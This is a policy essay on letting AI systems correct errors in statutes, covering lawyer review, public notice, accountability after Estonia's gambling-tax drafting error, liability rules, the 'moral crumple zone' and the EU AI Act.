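Lobbyists, however, have long slipped favourable wording past lawyers, and a lawyer may well approve a change designed to look harmless. A 2013 Massachusetts bill to protect students' data appealed to privacy advocates, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and hoped to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. In their later article, Sanders and Schneier themselves say that the risks of AI-written law are "not dramatically different" from those people already live with.

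The suggested remedies are old ones, such as narrower bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and stricter disclosure of lobbying. A legislature could test whether a lawyer's review adds protection by hiring people to submit self-serving changes disguised as corrections, then comparing how many get through with and without the review.

### People need notice of changes

Courts expect people to know the law, and ignorance of it is generally no defence to a criminal charge. A business that has planned around one version of a clause needs to learn of a change before it breaches the new version.

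A tiny edit can have a large effect if it changes a reference. When Virginia reviewed its administrative code, it found that roughly 70% of the 335,000 requirements were in outside documents, such as technical standards, that the regulations refer to. Changing one number in such a reference could replace one set of obligations with another.

A lawyer's approval doesn't inform the public of a change, though, so this is an argument for publishing changes well. Software could list the old and new wording of each change and email people who had asked for updates on that statute. Few businesses could follow fifty small edits a week, but a government could publish its corrections together on two fixed dates a year. Some errors would then stay in force up to six months longer.

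Leaving errors alone also makes it harder for people to know what the law requires. Ho and colleagues argue that a code full of obsolete and unenforceable provisions is no longer a reliable statement of the law. A person who reads an uncorrected clause may follow a rule that officials stopped applying years ago.

### Drafters may lose their skill

Lawyers who no longer correct errors may get worse at noticing them. Junior drafters probably learn a lot from correcting other people's mistakes, and would lose that training. Palmirani and colleagues raise a related problem based on the constitutional principle of continuity of power, which requires public authorities to keep functioning without interruption. A parliament should therefore not depend so heavily on AI that a breakdown stops its work. In their view, the principle limits both the full automation of parliamentary processes and the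 total replacement of staff.

A breakdown in a correction system would be less urgent than one in a voting system, since most old errors can wait a week. Losing experienced drafters would do more lasting damage, because a parliament without them could not easily tell whether its software was getting worse, or judge a rival product.

How much skill drafters would lose is uncertain. They would still write new bills, which is harder than correcting a reference, and the little evidence from law students does not clearly show a loss. A drafting office could have its lawyers check a few bills without AI every year and see whether they found fewer errors over time. It could also keep some corrections for trainees, even if the software could make them without help.

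### Autonomy for mechanical errors only

One compromise is to let AI correct mechanical errors without review and send all other errors to a lawyer. Many of the arguments for keeping the lawyer are weak when the error is a misspelling. But somebody has to decide which errors are mechanical, and each way of deciding has a weakness.

| Who sorts the errors | What a lawyer reads | How a harmful change could get through |
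|---|---|---|
| The legislature, with a list of permitted types | Changes of other types | A permitted type, such as a comma, alters somebody's rights |
| A lawyer | Every proposed change, at least briefly | The lawyer sorts in a hurry |
| The AI system | Only the changes it refers | It classifies a substantive change as mechanical |
| A program with fixed rules | Changes that fail a rule | Nobody wrote a rule for that kind of harm |

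If a lawyer sorts the proposed corrections into mechanical ones and ones that need judgment, the office saves little time, because deciding that a change is harmless takes much of the same reading as approving it. The office saves a lot of time if the AI sorts them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposed corrections are mechanical and 100 need judgment, and that the AI sorts 97% of each group correctly. The lawyer would then read 124 changes instead of 1,000, but three changes that needed judgment would become law without a lawyer reading them.

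Those three would probably be worse than average. A system that misreads a clause badly enough to propose the wrong repair is also likely to classify that repair as harmless. This is the main weakness of the compromise, and a second AI system with similar training might not fix it.

Correction without a lawyer is safer when lawmakers have already settled the policy question and a program can check the result. One example comes from property records, not statutes. In 2021 California required its counties to redact racial covenants, clauses in old deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a property. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton, including Stanford's Ho, helped Santa Clara County automate the search and redaction. Ho and colleagues report that in tests their model found 99% of the racial covenants, with no false positives. California had already decided what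 to do with these clauses, so the model only had to recognise them.

A program may be able to make some statutory corrections without a lawyer's review. If a legislature renumbers an act and publishes a table that gives exactly one new number for each old one, a program can update the references in other acts. This doesn't work when one section becomes several. The US health department split one section on training doctors into nine, so the new number had to be worked out separately for each old citation. A program might also correct a consolidated text that differs from what parliament enacted, since the amending acts settle what it should say, but software can still make mistakes there. The US House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing law. Palmirani and colleagues gave its accuracy as 90% in 2024. It displays an alert when it cannot carry out an amendment, for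 instance because of a drafting error, and a person then has to work out what the drafter meant.

For corrections like these, a lawyer could approve the rule and its test cases once, and the software could then make each change. It is unclear how many errors this would cover. More than half of the entries in the recent Australian record of editorial changes concern amendments that misdescribed the text they were meant to change. An editor has to work out which text the drafter meant, so most of these errors would still go to a lawyer.

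## Who answers for a wrong correction

After the gambling tax error became public in January 2026, Jürgen Ligi, the finance minister, told ERR News that parliament had made the mistake and that the whole finance committee shared responsibility. Tanel Tein, who had led the bill, blamed officials in Ligi's ministry. In March the Chancellery of the Riigikogu, parliament's permanent staff, dismissed Piia Schultz, the adviser who had handled the text. She is the only person known to have lost a job over the error.

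### The dismissal of Piia Schultz

Schultz (spelled Schults in some reports) had advised a parliamentary committee for 32 years. In Estonia News' *Official dismissed over faulty gambling tax legislation to contest the decision*, she calls the mistake terrible but says it was the first of its kind in her career. She had received a reward for her work the year before.

It is unclear how much the error contributed to Schultz's dismissal. Antero Habicht, the chancellery's director, said in SBC News' *Estonia iGaming hub plans hit roadblock as long-serving adviser dismissed* (2026) that the error had triggered the disciplinary proceedings, but that other circumstances had come out during them. According to ERR News, the chancellery accused Schultz of negligence and of damaging parliament's reputation by talking to the press. She had told the newspaper Eesti Ekspress that a law needs time to mature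 and that one wrong word can be very costly. It seemed to her that the interview mattered more than the error.

Several politicians thought the penalty too harsh. Ligi said in SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026) that the penalty seemed unfair and that nobody should be "executed" for leaving in an extra word. Lauri Hussar, the speaker, had advised against the dismissal. Some members collected signatures for her reinstatement, but Hussar said parliament should not meddle in the chancellery's staffing.

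Külli Taro divides the responsibility among three groups. Members answer for the law because they vote for it, and those on the finance committee also answer for reviewing it thoroughly. The chancellery answers for the legal and technical quality of the text. Within the chancellery, the committee's adviser must make sure the text matches both the proposed amendments and the will of the legislature.

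For this bill, those two duties conflicted, because none of the committee's formal amendments removed the surplus word. To catch it, Schultz had to notice that the amendments failed to carry out what members wanted, which is harder than checking that staff had copied them correctly. She also said the process was too rushed. Taro replied that she had more than a week after the second reading ended on 19 November, when only technical corrections remained. But Taro added that the error had started with the Finance Ministry and that a court would have to settle the details.

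Schultz said in March that she would sue. No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Explaining, discipline, payment and repair

Being accountable for a wrong correction can mean explaining it, facing discipline, paying for the harm or putting it right. In Estonia, different people did each of these. Tein and Ligi gave rival explanations, Schultz took the punishment, and casinos and taxpayers paid for the harm. Tein introduced the correcting bill, and the Riigikogu's *Agenda for the 4th Working Week* (2026) listed Annely Akkermann, still chair of the finance committee, to present it.

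No AI was involved in that error. The table shows who could answer, in each sense, for a lawyer's own mistake, an AI system's mistake that a lawyer approved, and an AI system's mistake that nobody reviewed.

| | A lawyer's own error | An AI proposal that a lawyer approved | An AI change that nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining it | The lawyer | The lawyer, for the approval; saved records, for the proposal | Saved records, and the official who authorised the system |
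| Facing discipline | The lawyer | The lawyer, and perhaps whoever set the workload | Perhaps the official who authorised the system |
| Paying for the harm | The state, in a few cases | The state, in a few cases | The state, in a few cases |
| Putting it right | The legislature, or the publishing office if the error is editorial | The same bodies | The same bodies, after a search for similar mistakes |

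A committee can ask a lawyer why a clause reads as it does, though the answer may be incomplete or self-serving. It can also ask a lawyer who approved an AI proposal why it looked right. Questioning the AI system months later is much less useful, because the model, which may be a newer version by then, will generate a new answer rather than recall what happened. Even the reasons a model gives at the time may leave out something that influenced its wording. An office that wants to explain its AI's changes later therefore has to save the instruction, the documents the model read and the model's full output at the time of each change.

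AI affects discipline more than the other three. If a lawyer drafts a bad clause, an employer can ask whether a careful lawyer would have done the same. That standard is harder to apply to a lawyer reviewing an AI correction, because careful reviewers also miss many errors, especially those that look correct. It would be fairer to judge whether the reviewer opened the related provisions and took a reasonable amount of time than to punish every miss. If nobody reviewed the change, the employer can withdraw the software or discipline an official who put it into use without testing it.

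Severe penalties can also make errors harder to find. SBC News reports that the chancellery learned of the gambling error from the press, a week after someone first spotted it. Officials who have seen a colleague dismissed may be slower to report their own mistakes. To address this problem in American aviation, NASA has run a scheme since the 1970s that lets pilots report unintentional violations. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A drafting office could make a similar promise to lawyers who report approving a bad change.

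Using AI doesn't change who has the legal power to correct a mistake. But whoever corrects an AI system's mistake should also search for the same mistake elsewhere.

### What an injured person can recover

Estonian law protects members of parliament much better than their staff. Under section 62 of the constitution, members bear no legal liability for their votes. Parliament's chancellery is a state authority under the *Civil Service Act* (Riigi Teataja), so its advisers face ordinary civil service discipline. Members answer to voters, and the next election is due in March 2027.

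Estonia's State Liability Act lets people claim compensation for harm from a faulty law only if the state seriously breached an obligation, that obligation comes from a directly applicable rule, and the claimant belongs to a group that the law has especially harmed.

If parliament had corrected the gambling tax with the broad "remote gambling" wording, online bookmakers would have been taxed twice. A bookmaker with €1 million in takings after paying out winnings would have owed €110,000 instead of €55,000. Bookmakers are a small group, so they could probably show that the law had especially harmed them, but it's much less certain that a court would call a badly worded clause a serious breach. They might do better to argue that the double tax was unconstitutional and ask for a refund.

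If an AI system had put the same words into the consolidated text without a vote, the bookmakers would have a stronger case. The words would not be law, so the bookmakers could reclaim the second tax because they never owed it. To recover further losses, such as those from a business closing because of the tax, they would have to rely on the general rules about unlawful acts by public authorities. Under those rules, an authority is not liable if it could not have prevented the harm even with full diligence. The publishing office might argue that it had tested the software well, and a court would have to decide how much testing counts as diligence.

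An injured person is even less likely to get a remedy in the United States. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, and in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) the Supreme Court extended this protection to aides who help with that work. Legislative counsel who approved an AI system's wording for a bill would very likely be protected too. A publishing office's protection is less certain. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), parents sued over a congressional report that named schoolchildren. The Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune but that the officials who printed and distributed the report were not automatically immune, although the parents eventually lost.

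Suing the federal government is also difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for employees' negligence but excludes those based on misrepresentation, which courts take to include careless misstatements. That exclusion would probably apply to someone who lost money by relying on a wrong official text.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, had asked Navy staff how much he could earn from other work. They gave him a rule that Congress had already changed. He took extra work as a school bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of his pension. The Supreme Court held that the government could not pay him money that the statute did not allow, even though its own staff had misinformed him. A person who relied on a wrong AI edit in a published benefits law could be in the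 same position.

The software vendor is also hard to hold liable. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss, and most harm from a badly worded statute is financial. The government could sue the vendor under their contract, but software contracts often cap liability. For example, a cap set at an annual fee of €50,000 would cover just over 1% of a €4 million loss.

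A government that buys a correction tool may have no contract with the developer of the underlying model. The developer could also argue that the vendor chose the instructions and the government chose to rely on the result. But only the developer can correct a misreading in the model itself, so a government should at least have a way to report one.

When the public loses money, there is usually nobody to sue. The Riigikogu considered a supplementary budget that would pass the casinos' donations, and the income tax operators had paid on them, to the Cultural Endowment. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said in August that the government had already made up the missing funds, according to SBC News (2026). Taxpayers therefore covered whatever the donations did not.

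### The moral crumple zone

In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

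One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made the situation worse by acting on what they saw, and much of the early blame went to them.

In a later case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was plainly at fault, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking.

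A lawyer who nominally reviews an AI system's corrections could easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had little chance to catch. If the lawyer has to approve 1,000 changes in a 40-hour week, each gets 2.4 minutes, which is enough time to notice a misspelling but not to read another act and the committee papers. If one of the changes abolished a tax, the record would name the lawyer but not the manager who set the quota or the vendor who supplied the tool.

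Whether the lawyer deserved the blame would depend on how much control they really had. An employer can reasonably hold a lawyer to a professional standard if the lawyer has enough time, can see the related provisions and can reject changes without penalty. Without those conditions, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the review. An office could test its reviewers' control in advance by asking them to refuse a batch they cannot check properly and seeing whether managers accept the refusal.

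Schultz's case has some of the same features, although no machine was involved. She was the last specialist to handle a text that ministry officials and politicians had shaped, and she took the penalty for a failure that they shared. But she had real influence over the wording, and she accepts that she made a mistake. Her case suggests that a parliament can push blame down to its staff even when it doesn't use software.

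If AI corrected statutes without a reviewer, the blame for a wrong correction might fall on the technician who runs the program or the editor who publishes its output. Either would have even less control over the wording than a reviewer has.

### Disclosure, records and reversal

Disclosing AI use before a vote would let members decide how closely to read a bill. A statement that drafters used AI would soon become meaningless, because most offices will use it for something. Listing the passages that AI wrote or changed, and whether a lawyer reviewed each one, would help more.

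The Estonian parliament (Riigikogu)'s list of amendments to the gambling bill is a good model for a public record of changes. Each entry gives the new wording, an explanation, the proposer and the committee's decision. The first entry, for example, changes the bill's title because Estonian drafting rules do not allow the title of an amending bill to list more than three acts. A record of AI corrections could add the old wording, the model version, the documents it read and the person who approved the change.

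The record would also have to cover working drafts. A log of every edit would have shown within minutes whether someone removed the surplus word in November, as Tein says, and who restored it.

Daily Baltic's *Court rejects Tõnis Rebbas’s compensation claim* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former manager at a state property company, who sought about €75,000 because the authorities had shared information about him with his employer. The Estonian court accepted a prosecutor's oral permission for this, but said that it must be possible to verify afterwards that the permission existed, who gave it and what it covered. The case did not involve AI or legislation, but the principle fits the approval of corrections. If a lawyer clicks "accept all" and the system doesn't save the wording on the screen, nobody can later establish what the lawyer approved.

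Naming the official who approved each change gives the public someone to question, but it can also leave that official to take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent, a problem known as the "moral crumple zone". The record should therefore also name the person who set the official's workload and the person who authorised the system. For changes that no lawyer reviewed, the record would name only those two people, and it should link to the test results they relied on.

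Notice before a change takes effect and a quick way to reverse it both work best if the government decides the details in advance. For editorial changes, the publishing office could keep the old text ready and name someone with the power to restore it the same day. Parliament could set aside regular time to fix mistakes in the corrections it has enacted itself.

Reversing a wrong correction doesn't settle what happens to people who followed the wrong text. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, gives a defence to people who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. A law authorising AI editing could go further and protect anyone who relied on either the original or the corrected text, in civil matters too. That would have helped someone like Richmond, though the government would have to pay for it.

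### Parliamentary guidelines and the EU AI Act

In December 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on parliaments' own use of AI, including in work on legislation. The guidelines call for transparency, accountability and human oversight, but they are advisory, so each parliament can adapt or ignore them. They also say little about who should compensate anyone harmed by a wrong correction.

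The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules do not seem to reach legislative drafting. It imposes duties such as record-keeping and human oversight on AI systems with uses it lists as "high-risk". The list includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, and AI meant to influence how people vote in elections, but not AI that helps a parliament write or correct statutes.

One of the Act's transparency rules might apply. An organisation must disclose its use of AI to generate or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. A consolidated statute arguably fits that description, although the drafters were probably thinking of news. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Fully autonomous correction might therefore require a public notice, while semi-autonomous correction would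 not. This gives governments a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because even a weak review might remove the duty to disclose.

Other recent legislation covers automated decisions about individuals. In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament approved a legal basis for fully automated administrative decisions and for benefits that people receive without applying, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). If such a system applies a wrongly corrected statute, the error could affect thousands of people before any official notices.

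### Estonia's agent code

The Estonian Government also announced in June, in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would get official identities with limited powers. An agent might be allowed to prepare a document but not to make a payment. Michal said it must be clear who acts for whom and who is ultimately responsible.

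Under Estonia's plan for AI agents, responsibility would stay with people. Luukas Ilves, who built the error-checking tool for bills, explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan extends the country's existing system for delegating authority and does not make agents legal persons. He rejects the idea, suggested by some headlines, that Estonia was giving legal rights to machines.

By October the plan had narrowed. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first only individuals would be able to register an agent, and only one each. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft incomplete and contradictory. Arne Ansper, a manager there, said registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that agents would also need strong authentication and a way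 to sign. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act and still needs parliament's approval.

The code, as the government described it in October, would do little to help with correcting statutes. A correction system would work for parliament or a ministry, and neither could register an agent. An adviser could perhaps register the system personally, but then an official register would link one employee to a tool that the whole institution had chosen. The code would also show only whom the agent acted for, so people would still need a record of a particular change to find out whether anyone had checked it.
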